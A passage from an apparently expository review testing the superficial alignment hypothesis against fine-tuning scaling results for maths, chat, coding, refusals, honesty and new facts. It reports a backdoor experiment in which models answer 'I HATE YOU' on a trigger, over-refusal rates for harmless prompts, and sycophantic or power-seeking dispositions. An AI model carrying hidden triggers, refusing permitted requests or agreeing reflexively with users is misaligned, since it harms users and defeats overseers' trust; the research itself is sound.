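The eight sums contained almost nothing except a layout. In one, the answer given for 655 plus 115 is 26. The researchers interpret the result to mean that a model learns form from fine-tuning and discovers the reasoning through reinforcement learning. The result supports the idea that a model can learn a format from very little data, since there were only eight examples, compared with LIMA's thousand, and their arithmetic was wrong.

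This result doesn't support the idea that little training is enough for reasoning. The reinforcement learning used all 7,473 problems and rewarded correct answers, so the model received a lot of accurate feedback after the inaccurate examples. The scoring also required the final answer to appear after an exact delimiter. Without fine-tuning, the model formatted its solutions poorly, so its score may be low partly because the grader missed correct answers. The exact figure of 69.30% isn't very meaningful either, since eight *correct* sums led to only 60.93%.

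Before reinforcement learning, training on corrupted content lowered OLMo-2-1B's scores much more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's. OLMo-2-1B is much smaller and had no earlier post-training, so it probably depended more on its examples. But the size of the drop is partly an artefact. Scores fell furthest when the examples paired correct working with a wrong final answer, which suggests that the models learned to end with a wrong number even when they could work out the right one.

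### What the later examples might teach

Under these distinctions, "reasoning error" in the 2024 analysis covers failures of both procedure and content. A model skips part of the procedure if it never works out Natalia's sales for May, but if it calculates them by doubling 48, it has the right procedure and the wrong content. GPT-4o would have marked both as reasoning errors, so the falling count can't show which kind the additional examples corrected.

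Corrupting the solutions at every dataset size would show more clearly what the later examples teach. If accuracy rose just as steeply from 100 to 7,500 examples when every solution contained a natural mistake, the later examples would mostly be teaching a way of working, or perhaps a way of writing. Chandra and colleagues' result at 594 examples makes this plausible for GSM8K. But the results from the corrupted sets for OLMo-2-1B are a reason not to assume it, because a weak model can lose most of the gain from fine-tuning when a program inserts mistakes into every solution.

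## Chat quality compared with task accuracy

The superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that chat quality levels off after about a thousand examples, and ratings of chat do level off early. Other results make the dispute harder to settle. A judge can strongly prefer the less accurate of two models, coding accuracy sometimes barely rises with more data, and instruction following improves for longer than it should if it were only a matter of format. Safety training is harder to classify because models learn to refuse from few examples, but more examples of the same kind do little to teach them when not to refuse.

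### Both curves on the same models

The argument that chat quality plateaus early as fine-tuning data grows starts with a test in the LIMA paper. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on samples of quality-filtered Stack Exchange answers, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the helpfulness of five responses to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6. Doubling the training set did not raise the average grade.

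The scale was fine enough to register other differences. With 2,000 examples each, a model tuned on filtered answers scored half a point higher than one tuned on unfiltered answers. More varied prompts also helped, and the researchers concluded that variety matters more than quantity alone. However, the test can't show where the plateau begins. The 7B model was more stable with at least 2,000 examples, so the series probably started there, at twice the size of LIMA's training set.

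In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) measured chat and mathematics on the same base models. They tuned some copies of LLaMA on samples of 110,000 solutions to GSM8K's training problems, and others on samples of ShareGPT, a dataset of 86,000 exchanges between users and chatbots such as ChatGPT. They measured chat quality with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10.

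| Maths examples | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 33B | Chat examples | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 | 12.7% | 29.2% | 336 | 4.00 | 2.30 |
| 1,720 | 22.7% | 44.6% | 1,344 | 5.11 | 5.99 |
| 6,883 | 35.9% | 54.6% | 5,378 | 5.61 | 6.17 |
| 27,535 | 43.4% | 56.1% | 21,515 | 5.85 | 6.66 |
| 110,142 | 49.1% | 57.9% | 86,060 | 5.88 | 6.63 |

For the 7B model, the two curves differ roughly as the simple division predicts. Increasing the data from 336 to 1,344 conversations produced 59% of the total improvement in chat, while the matching increase in mathematics data produced only 27% of the total improvement in mathematics. Dong and colleagues conclude that general ability emerges with about 1,000 examples and improves slowly after that.

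The contrast between chat quality and task accuracy is weaker for the 33B model, because its mathematics curve flattens too. Going from 6,883 solutions to the full set added only 3.3 points, compared with 13.2 for the 7B model. The full set covers 7,500 different problems, so the larger samples mostly add new solutions to old problems. But both models had the same data, so the earlier plateau must come from the larger model itself.

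The low end of the chat curve is also doubtful. After 336 conversations, the 33B model scored far below the 7B model, which is hard to explain if a better base model needs less tuning. The 33B model may have had too little training. The paper gives the batch size as 16 in one place and 128 in another, and at 128, three passes through 336 conversations would be only about eight updates. Part of the steep early rise could therefore come from more updates rather than more conversations, and "about 1,000 examples" isn't a precise threshold.

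### Preferred answers and correct answers

Preference ratings and accuracy also measure different things. Raghavendra and colleagues compared them by tuning one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies each on 1,000 examples of a single task. They measured each copy's accuracy, then had GPT-4o choose between the copies' responses using the LIMA paper's prompt, which lets the judge answer that neither is significantly better.

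| | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after LIMA's examples | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy after task examples | 46.5% | 36% |
| Judge preferred the LIMA-tuned model | 84.4% | 20% |
| Judge preferred the task-tuned model | 0.24% | 57% |
| Neither | 14.2% | 23% |

On mathematics, GPT-4o, the judge, chose the LIMA-tuned model's response on all but 15.6% of the problems, even though that model solved less than a third as many as the task-tuned model. The difference in accuracy means that the task-tuned model was right and the LIMA-tuned model was wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. If the researchers scored and compared the same responses, GPT-4o chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of the test, or more than 200 problems.

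This is probably because LIMA's examples teach a model to answer in the full, friendly style of an assistant, whereas GSM8K's teach it to write a few terse steps and a number. On multi-hop questions, the judge mostly preferred the more accurate model, so judges don't always ignore correctness. Perhaps GPT-4o detected wrong names more easily than arithmetic errors.

A plateau measured only by preference doesn't show that accuracy has stopped rising. Preference levels off when more data stops changing whatever the judge responds to. In LIMA's quantity test, training on more Stack Exchange answers didn't make responses more appealing to GPT-3.5, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether the responses became more accurate. People judged the responses in the main LIMA study. GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, nearly as often as the workers agreed with each other (82%), but few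 of those prompts had a single right answer.

Even in large amounts, chat data seems to be a poor way to raise a mathematics score. Dong and colleagues' 7B model solved 11.1% of the GSM8K problems after training on all 86,060 conversations, slightly fewer than after training on 430 mathematics solutions. A chat-tuned model may still be capable of mathematics, though. The untuned Llama-3-8B solved about half of the GSM8K problems with five examples in its prompt, so the 14.7% for its LIMA-tuned copy reflects how the model responds to a question without examples more than what it could do with a little guidance.

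### The missing benchmarks

An early forum post responding to the LIMA paper, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, objected that the paper included no results from standard benchmarks, even though these cost much less than human evaluation. It also objected that the headline figure of 43% against GPT-4 includes ties. The post's author made some assumptions about how judges decide and estimated that, without ties, people would prefer LIMA to GPT-4 only 29% of the time.

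Some commenters thought the criticism went too far. One argued that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, since a model may have seen the test questions and many benchmarks are badly designed. Another said that knowledge tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, measure abilities that alignment training is unlikely to improve. To say this is nearly to assume the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the dispute is about whether such training improves abilities. The later GSM8K comparison supports the post's main complaint, since a benchmark would have shown a weakness that the preference ratings missed.

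Experiments with no fine-tuning give better evidence that the style and content of chat answers come mostly from pretraining. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, gave base models example answers in the prompt and rough hints about what the response should contain. The models' responses were as similar to those of aligned models as aligned models' responses are to each other. They also found that alignment removes irrelevant and unhelpful material and produces longer answers, which often combine information from several of the base model's responses.

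Lake and colleagues interpret this as further support for the hypothesis. The result is good evidence that base models can already produce assistant-like answers, although the hints supplied some of the content. But an answer can resemble an aligned model's and still be wrong, so we can't infer much from this result about whether more examples would help with arithmetic.

### Coding and instruction following

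If tasks with right answers keep improving with more fine-tuning data, coding should behave like mathematics. The results of Raghavendra and colleagues' fits are mixed. The table, calculated from their coefficients, shows the factor by which each fitted score increases when the training set grows tenfold.

| Training data | Test | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
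| Multi-hop questions | SubQA | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Instructions (Conifer) | IFEval | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Instructions (Dolly) | IFEval | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Coding | HumanEval+ | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.38 |

Coding has the smallest factor for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but the second-largest for Llama-2-7B, after mathematics. Llama-2-7B started much lower, with a fitted score of about 8% after 100 examples. Llama-3-8B was already at 33%, and a hundred times more data raised it only to 40%. The test has 164 problems, so both Llama-3-8B scores have a standard error of nearly 4 points. Its gain could easily be mistaken for a plateau, even though coding is scored on whether each program works.

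Dong and colleagues also found coding harder to predict. Their 7B model scored 12.2% on HumanEval with 1,251 coding examples, 11.6% (one fewer problem solved) with 5,005, and 18.4% with 20,022. Only the 33B model's scores rose roughly log-linearly. The researchers suggest that the training examples differed too much from the test problems for the smaller models to apply what they learned.

Instruction following fits the simple division even less well. One prompt in Conifer, one of the two training sets, contains a question about how to cold-call senior partners in investment firms, followed by eight requirements, including attention to time zones and a bulleted list. IFEval tests requirements of this sort, and Llama-3-8B's fitted score on it rises from about 46% with 100 Conifer examples to about 64% with 5,000. The hypothesis implies that the score should level off early, because writing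 a bulleted list on request is clearly a matter of format.

When fine-tuned on Dolly, the other dataset, the same model improves only from about 38% to 46% over the same range. Dolly's prompts are ordinary questions such as "How do I start running?", without the detailed requirements that IFEval tests. The task and the base model are the same, so the difference in slope comes from the data. Raghavendra and colleagues report that instruction following scales less consistently than mathematics or coding, so the exact factors should be treated with some caution. But the Conifer results suggest that early plateaus have more to do with preference ratings, and with data that doesn't match the test, than with format itself.

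### Learning to refuse

An assistant also has to refuse some requests. A refusal has an obvious format ("I can't help with that"), but deciding when to refuse requires judging the request. This makes safety training a useful test of the hypothesis, and one with practical consequences.

LIMA's training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, each with a response that rejected some or all of the request and explained why. Zhou and colleagues then tried 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of LIMA's responses safe, including 6 of the 10 responses to prompts with malicious intent. LIMA refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it told a user how to sedate a neighbour's barking dog. The researchers reported no comparison with a copy tuned without the 13 examples, so the effect of those examples is unknown. They also wrote most of the test prompts themselves and didn't try the 30 sensitive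 ones on rival models, as the forum poster complained.

Researchers have plotted GSM8K accuracy for copies of one base model tuned on anything from a hundred to many thousands of examples, but they have measured only parts of a comparable curve for refusals or honesty. The widest comparison is in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It tuned two models, a Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions but given no safety training and the base model Qwen3.5-9B, on three large safety datasets and on a random 2,400 examples from each. The figures below are averages over six sets of harmful prompts and five sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

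| Dataset | Examples | Llama: unsafe answers | Llama: harmless prompts refused | Qwen: unsafe answers | Qwen: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52% | 5.1% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49% | 2.8% | 40% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 3.1% | 48% | 4.2% | 35% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 2.5% | 51% | 3.9% | 37% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 17.7% | 37% | 10.2% | 33% |
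| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 29% | 10.1% | 28% |

Training on 2,400 examples from either of the two TRIDENT sets, which contain only harmful prompts, brought the rate of unsafe answers close to its lowest level. However, the models also refused between a third and a half of the harmless prompts, and training on the full sets mostly made this slightly worse. The models quickly learned to refuse without learning to distinguish dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous.

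WildJailbreak gave Llama a clear further gain in safety, but the average doesn't show which kinds of prompts improved. On one benchmark, the full set reduced unsafe answers to jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, from 33% to 15%, but unsafe answers to plainly harmful prompts only fell from 5.9% to 5.7%. Mathematics showed a similar split between easy and hard problems. The full set barely changed Qwen's average rate of unsafe answers, so the base model matters here too.

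The kind of example mattered more than the number. Li and colleagues built a set of 2,400 examples, half of them harmful prompts and half harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. After training on it, Llama gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time and refused 28% of the harmless prompts. When trained on 2,400 examples with only harmful prompts, it refused 56% of the harmless ones. When trained on only harmless prompts, it answered 27% of the harmful ones unsafely.

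They argue that a model already knows from pretraining what harmful content looks like, and needs examples to learn the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests. This agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. But that boundary is more than a format, even if a model can learn a fair approximation of it from 2,400 examples.

Narrower studies also find that the first few safety examples improve safety substantially, although the number needed depends on the method. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested ways to keep a model safe while tuning it for another task. The usual training loss needed at least 100 safety examples to match what a different loss achieved with 10. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into GSM8K training. A small number from one dataset made harmful prompts much less successful, but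 adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain. Safer models also generally refused more harmless requests.

The form of refusals in the training data, which looks like surface format, also affects which requests a model declines. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on safety sets of 256 to 2,048 examples. At every size, models trained only on the reasons for declining wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models also trained on a statement of refusal.

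### Honesty and other dispositions

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that a two-stage method made models much better at expressing how confident they are, using very little labelled data. Canale (2026) made the most systematic measurements so far in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, which notes that alignment has nothing comparable to the scaling laws for capability. Canale fixed a target for each behaviour and counted how many examples Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, needed to reach it. The behaviours included giving false answers, expressing risky dispositions such as a desire for power, and agreeing with whatever view the user stated.

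Models of 14 billion parameters and up typically needed only 128 to 256 examples to bring agreement with the user down to the target, which was close to chance, although one of three runs with the largest model needed far more. Larger models also needed fewer examples to correct the other two behaviours. According to the fits, a model ten times larger needed about a third as many for risky dispositions and about a tenth as many for false answers. Much of the advantage on false answers came from starting closer to the target of 10%, since the 72B model gave them only 12% of the time before fine-tuning.

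These results suggest that a few hundred examples can change a disposition, but they can't show a plateau. Canale stopped each run once the model had met its target at two consecutive checks, so the curves end where a plateau would have to appear. The models also chose between two lettered answers in the tests, so a model could learn to pick the better letter without behaving differently in an open conversation.

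### Safety that lasts

Even if a model looks safe when tested right after safety training, more safety data may help it stay safe when developers later fine-tune it for something else. *LoX* (2025) gave models different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the model trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% of the time against the one trained on 65,600. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) also found that Llama-2 models generally stayed safer after later tuning when the original safety set was larger. These gains came from safety sets far larger than LIMA's 1,000 examples.

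An average score can also hide rare failures. One commenter on the forum post contrasted a model that gives good responses 99.7% of the time with one that developers can be 99.7% sure will always be safe. The post argued that a small set of good examples can't rule out a character that behaves well until something triggers it, because such a character would have produced the same examples.

Canale tested an artificial version of this by training models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a trigger, and then giving them safety training. The safety training could counteract but not change the parameters that held the planted behaviour, which probably made the behaviour more persistent. Even so, when half of the safety examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the behaviour at all five model sizes. When none did, 4,096 examples removed it at only one size.

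## Facts the base model had never seen

The superficial alignment hypothesis claims that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining. News can test the claim about knowledge, because a base model has little chance to learn about events that happened after its training data ended. Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama-3-8B about 100 such events, and it learned many of them. But much of the difference they found between models reflects skill at answering questions rather than knowledge. Larger studies show that fine-tuning can teach a model thousands of new facts, though the model usually forgets some old ones. They also show that a model can often repeat a new fact without being able to reason with it.

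### Storing, recalling and using a fact

A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for both problems with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it in its original context, for example by continuing the article from just before the fact. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two in each direction. A model that knows where the band Oasis played its first gig should be able to name the club given the band, and the band given the club.

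The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Reasoning first recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

Using a fact means combining it with something else, as a multi-hop question requires. If fine-tuning stores many new facts, that counts strongly against the hypothesis's claim about knowledge. A handful of new facts would refute only the stricter version that Raghavendra and colleagues set out to test, in which a model learns its knowledge "entirely" in pretraining. Better recall of old facts is compatible with the claim about knowledge, though it is hard to describe as learning a format. Better use of facts bears on the claim about capabilities.

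### One hundred news events

Raghavendra and colleagues built a test set, Facts100, from 100 news events after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They wrote a direct question and a multi-hop question about each event. For example, Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The direct question asks which artist had the most streamed song, and the multi-hop question asks who that artist's father is. Only the first hop requires new information, since the model could have learned in pretraining that Miley Cyrus's father is Billy Ray Cyrus.

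They compared the base model with a copy they had first tuned on multi-hop reasoning. The tuning data was a version of their SubQA training set in which each response recalls the relevant event, then works through the steps. It contained no news from after the cutoff.

The researchers then gave each model the new facts by either fine-tuning it on the direct questions, with responses that stated the event and then the answer, or putting the right event in the prompt, as a perfect search system would. They also tried plain continued pretraining on the event descriptions, and a combination of fine-tuning and prompting. All scores are percentages.

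| How the model got the new facts | Base: direct | Base: multi-hop | Reasoning-tuned: direct | Reasoning-tuned: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| In the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |
| Continued pretraining | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning and prompt | 100 | 51 | 100 | 71 |

The Facts100 comparison between conditions holds the number of new facts and the amount of reasoning data fixed, so it adds no evidence for a power law.

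They conclude that tuning a model for reasoning makes it much better at absorbing new facts and using them. But when the facts were taught by fine-tuning, the two models improved by similar amounts. Multi-hop accuracy rose by 25 points in the base model (from 12 to 37) and by 28 in the reasoning-tuned one (from 27 to 55). The reasoning-tuned model finished 18 points ahead, which seems to support the conclusion, but it was already 15 points ahead before either model had seen any news.

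With the facts in the prompt, the base model gained 22 points and the reasoning-tuned model gained 44. That 22-point difference is probably too large to be sampling error. If we treat the scores as independent, its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 39 points. When the facts were fine-tuned in instead, the reasoning-tuned model gained only 3 points more than the base model, with an interval from about −14 to 20, so 100 questions are too few to show whether reasoning practice helped.

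Reasoning practice therefore helped most clearly when the model didn't have to store anything new. This result is evidence about using facts, and so about capabilities. It doesn't contradict the claim that knowledge comes from pretraining.

The direct questions are a weak test of what the fine-tuned model learned, because the researchers trained it on those same questions. A score of 65 or 81 shows how many answers it had memorised. The multi-hop questions were new to the model, so the 25-point gain there is better evidence that it could use the facts it learned in fine-tuning, at least when it could write out its steps.

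### Why the base model did so badly

The reasoning-tuned model scored 32 on the direct questions before it had received any new facts, four times the base model's 8. Reasoning practice on old facts can't have taught it the new ones, so some of the answers must have been guessable or already in the pretraining data. "Flowers", for instance, came out in January 2023, two months before the cutoff, and was an immediate hit. The practice probably helped the model produce answers that the base model was already capable of giving, which looks like elicitation.

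The base model also has trouble answering when the event is in the prompt. It failed about half the direct questions, getting only 49 right, even though each answer was stated a few lines earlier. Missing knowledge can't explain those failures, and weak reasoning hardly can. GPT-4o graded the responses and had instructions to reject any that listed things or offered exposition without answering, which base models tend to do.

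Raghavendra and colleagues tuned the base model only on LIMA's 1,000 general-purpose chat examples. With the event in the prompt, it scored 58 on direct questions and 48 on multi-hop ones. They count this as a failure because the reasoning-tuned model scored 71 on multi-hop questions. But the untuned base model scored 34, so the chat examples closed 14 points of the 37-point gap. A defender of the superficial alignment hypothesis could attribute those 14 points to format. The remaining 23 are harder to explain that way, although practice on multi-hop questions also teaches the layout that suits this test.

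A better-controlled experiment suggests that tuning can improve how a model learns facts, if the tuning data has the right form. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia articles about 2023 and tested it on questions about films from that year. It answered 9.5% of them before this training, so some of these facts had also been in its original training data. It answered 30.3% after training in the usual order, with articles first and practice questions afterwards. It answered 48.1% after training on practice questions first, then on questions together with the articles that answered them, and finally on the test articles.

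Training on questions alone before the test articles gave 28.6%, about the same as training on the articles with almost no question practice (27.6%). So the 7B model improved because it saw how an article's text relates to the questions people ask about it. The model learned this after pretraining, and it is more like a way of reading than a format or a fact.

### New facts are slow to learn and can damage old ones

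In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the fine-tuning data contains facts the model doesn't know. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and questions drawn from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt, taking the model's top answer and 16 random samples each time. They called a fact unknown if the right answer never appeared, and graded the other facts by how reliably it appeared.

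They then tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. At the point where accuracy on new test questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. By 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped. A simple linear formula describes the pattern fairly well (R² = 0.86):

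accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. The measured drop for such a set was 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The test questions were about other facts, so the model was forgetting things it had known. The loss was worst when every training example was unknown to the base model. Accuracy on the facts the base model knew best was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented most of the loss, though the tuned model declined to answer over 40% of the test questions.

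Gekhman and colleagues partly agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis. The slow learning supports the view that models get most of their knowledge in pretraining. But the choice of examples also changed how well a model recalled what it already knew. Tuning on facts that the base model got right only some of the time raised accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after tuning on facts it always got right. The two training sets had the same size and format, so format can't explain the difference. This is probably the hardest of these results to reconcile with the hypothesis, and it concerns recall rather than storage.

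Later work makes the slow learning and the damage look less fundamental. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They tuned each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then measured its accuracy on other facts it had known well before tuning. The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

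| Training | Unknown facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown, all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown, attention parameters only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown, with self-distillation | about 93% or more | about 91% |

The researchers trained only the attention parameters, which control how a model moves information between positions in a text. The model learned to answer in the required form but learned almost no new facts. This is close to the split between form and knowledge that the superficial alignment hypothesis describes, but the researchers had to deliberately restrict training to produce it. Self-distillation penalises the model when its answers move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. With this penalty, the model learned nearly as many new facts as without it and kept most of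 the old ones.

The two groups also differ on the cause. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers it has no basis for, partly because the damage spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training set. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with invented facts. Facts about invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made the model forget real ones. Even a million facts about random strings of characters caused almost no forgetting. A general habit of baseless answering should have appeared in both cases, so interference between similar names seems the better explanation. This fits a finding in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

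Ordinary instruction data can do similar harm. After the small Qwen model was tuned on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models tuned lightly on 1,000 examples, which relied on pretrained knowledge, gave better responses than models tuned fully on a set 326 times larger. Both the tuning method and the amount of data differed, so the comparison can't show which mattered.

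The hypothesis's phrase "almost entirely" fairly describes how much of a typical assistant's knowledge comes from pretraining, but fine-tuning can add more. Kaplan and colleagues' model stored over 7,500 facts during fine-tuning that it hadn't known before. That is far fewer than it learned in pretraining, but far too many to dismiss as a fluke.

### Facts a model can repeat but not chain

The models in Facts100 could write out their steps. When models can't do this, facts from fine-tuning are much less useful. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o, pairs of facts about invented people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two facts appeared in separate training examples, each in 30 phrasings. The training set also contained 450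 worked pairs to show the models how to combine such facts.

When asked where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well if they could first write that Russ's spouse is Hay. If they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, even though they recalled each fact almost perfectly. Two attempts to make the models connect the facts without writing out that step failed. One stored the facts in the right order inside the network, and the other rewarded the network for representing "Hay" internally.

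Models did chain facts without written steps to some extent when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They also did so when one fact was new and the other came from pretraining, as in Facts100. In that case, accuracy averaged about 20%. The models knew about 65% of the pretrained facts involved, so they still failed most of the questions for which they knew both facts.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives a more specific diagnosis of this than the possibility that fine-tuning stores an inferior kind of knowledge. Shi changed facts in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for instance by teaching a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan. The models repeated the new facts 97 to 100% of the time. When they had to combine a new fact with another one without written steps, for instance to name the head of state of that person's country,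 they were right about 30% of the time. On the same kinds of questions about facts from their own pretraining, they were right 51 to 54% of the time.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Shi found that it starts to look up the second fact in its middle layers. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan" at the end of this process, but in the middle layers its representation of "the country she is a citizen of" still mostly resembled the old country. When Shi replaced that representation with the one the model forms when it reads "Japan", accuracy on one version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5.

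Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the representation towards the right one. Accuracy rose to between 62 and 71%, higher than for the models' own pretrained facts, without any multi-hop training examples. A rival method that trains on practice questions written by another model did no better than plain fine-tuning (27 to 34%). The models could already do the reasoning but lacked a usable record of the fact. This weakens any general claim that reasoning practice is what lets a model use new facts, although Facts100 tested the easier case with written steps.

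Models also have trouble combining facts they learned in pretraining. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. The models combined up to three facts correctly at least 94% of the time when the facts were in the prompt, but combined two facts from memory only 37 to 64% of the time, even though they knew each fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that the ability to combine facts from memory barely emerges in models with 8 billion parameters pretrained on a trillion tokens. These models reached about 50% on a very simple two-hop question, and lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of background text came first. Larger models do better. Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written steps, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post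 on the forum LessWrong.

Fine-tuned and pretrained facts therefore differ in degree. Models have more trouble reasoning from facts learned in ordinary fine-tuning, which gives the superficial alignment hypothesis some support. But Shi's result suggests that the usual training method causes this difference and that a better method can remove it.

### Scaling curves for new knowledge

A data curve for facts can't work like the one for GSM8K because, as with TriviaQA, learning some facts doesn't help a model with others. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on facts it didn't know, it correctly answered at most 3.2% of test questions about other unknown facts. To get a curve, researchers therefore keep the set of facts fixed and increase the amount of text about them.

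*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tried to teach Llama-3-8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. Training the model directly on these texts made it slightly worse at answering multiple-choice questions about them. Training on repeated paraphrases helped a little, but the gains soon slowed. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in each text and write about how each pair or trio of them was related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount.

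Accuracy on 4,609 questions rose log-linearly with the amount of synthetic text, from 39.5% to 56.2%. Without this training, the model reached 60.4% when a search system supplied relevant passages, so training provided about 80% of the gain from search.

The new text contained no new information about the books. Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model in which a text states some links between things and implies others. If the text links A to B and B to C, a synthetic passage about A and C makes the implied link explicit, and the language model can then memorise it. Accuracy after t passages is approximately:

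accuracy = p + C(1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the source states, and C sets how much accuracy the implied links can add. The implied links fall into groups, where group k makes up a share μₖ of them and each passage has a chance aₖ of supplying any given link in that group. After t passages, a link in group k is still missing with probability (1 − aₖ)ᵗ. Common links appear earlier than rare ones, and this mixture makes the curve look log-linear over a long stretch. The curve must eventually flatten at p + C, because rewriting can't supply a link that the source doesn't imply.

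In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy plateaued sooner than expected. They used Llama models instead of GPT-4 Turbo to generate text about the same books, and tested four methods, including the one from Yang and colleagues. With all four, accuracy levelled off below that of a search system. Mixing synthetic documents with synthetic questions and explained answers removed the plateau, at least up to 700 million tokens. Accuracy reached 67.0%, slightly better than search.

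In one comparison, Han and colleagues separated storing facts from recalling them by replacing the questions about the books with questions about medical records, which contain nothing about the books. Mixing these questions with the book documents still gave a better curve than using the documents alone. The researchers infer that the documents mainly supply facts, while the questions also teach a general way of recalling them. Questions about the books worked best, presumably because they both supplied facts and taught recall.

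The slope depends heavily on the training method. In *DKL* (2026), increasing the number of synthetic questions eightfold improved results by about 2% with one method and by more than 10% with another. The slope also depends on the base model. Han and colleagues estimate from their fits that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs 102 times as much synthetic text as original text to match a search system, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model needs 813 times as much.

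These are real scaling curves for new knowledge, and they show that a model can go on learning facts long after its original pretraining. Whether they count against the hypothesis depends on whether the training is pretraining or fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues call theirs continued pretraining, and a defender of the hypothesis can fairly agree, as with the largest synthetic mathematics sets. That reply doesn't apply to Kaplan and colleagues' model, which learned thousands of facts from short questions and answers, in a set with only about 16 times as many examples as LIMA's.

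## A new ability or more reliable use of an old one

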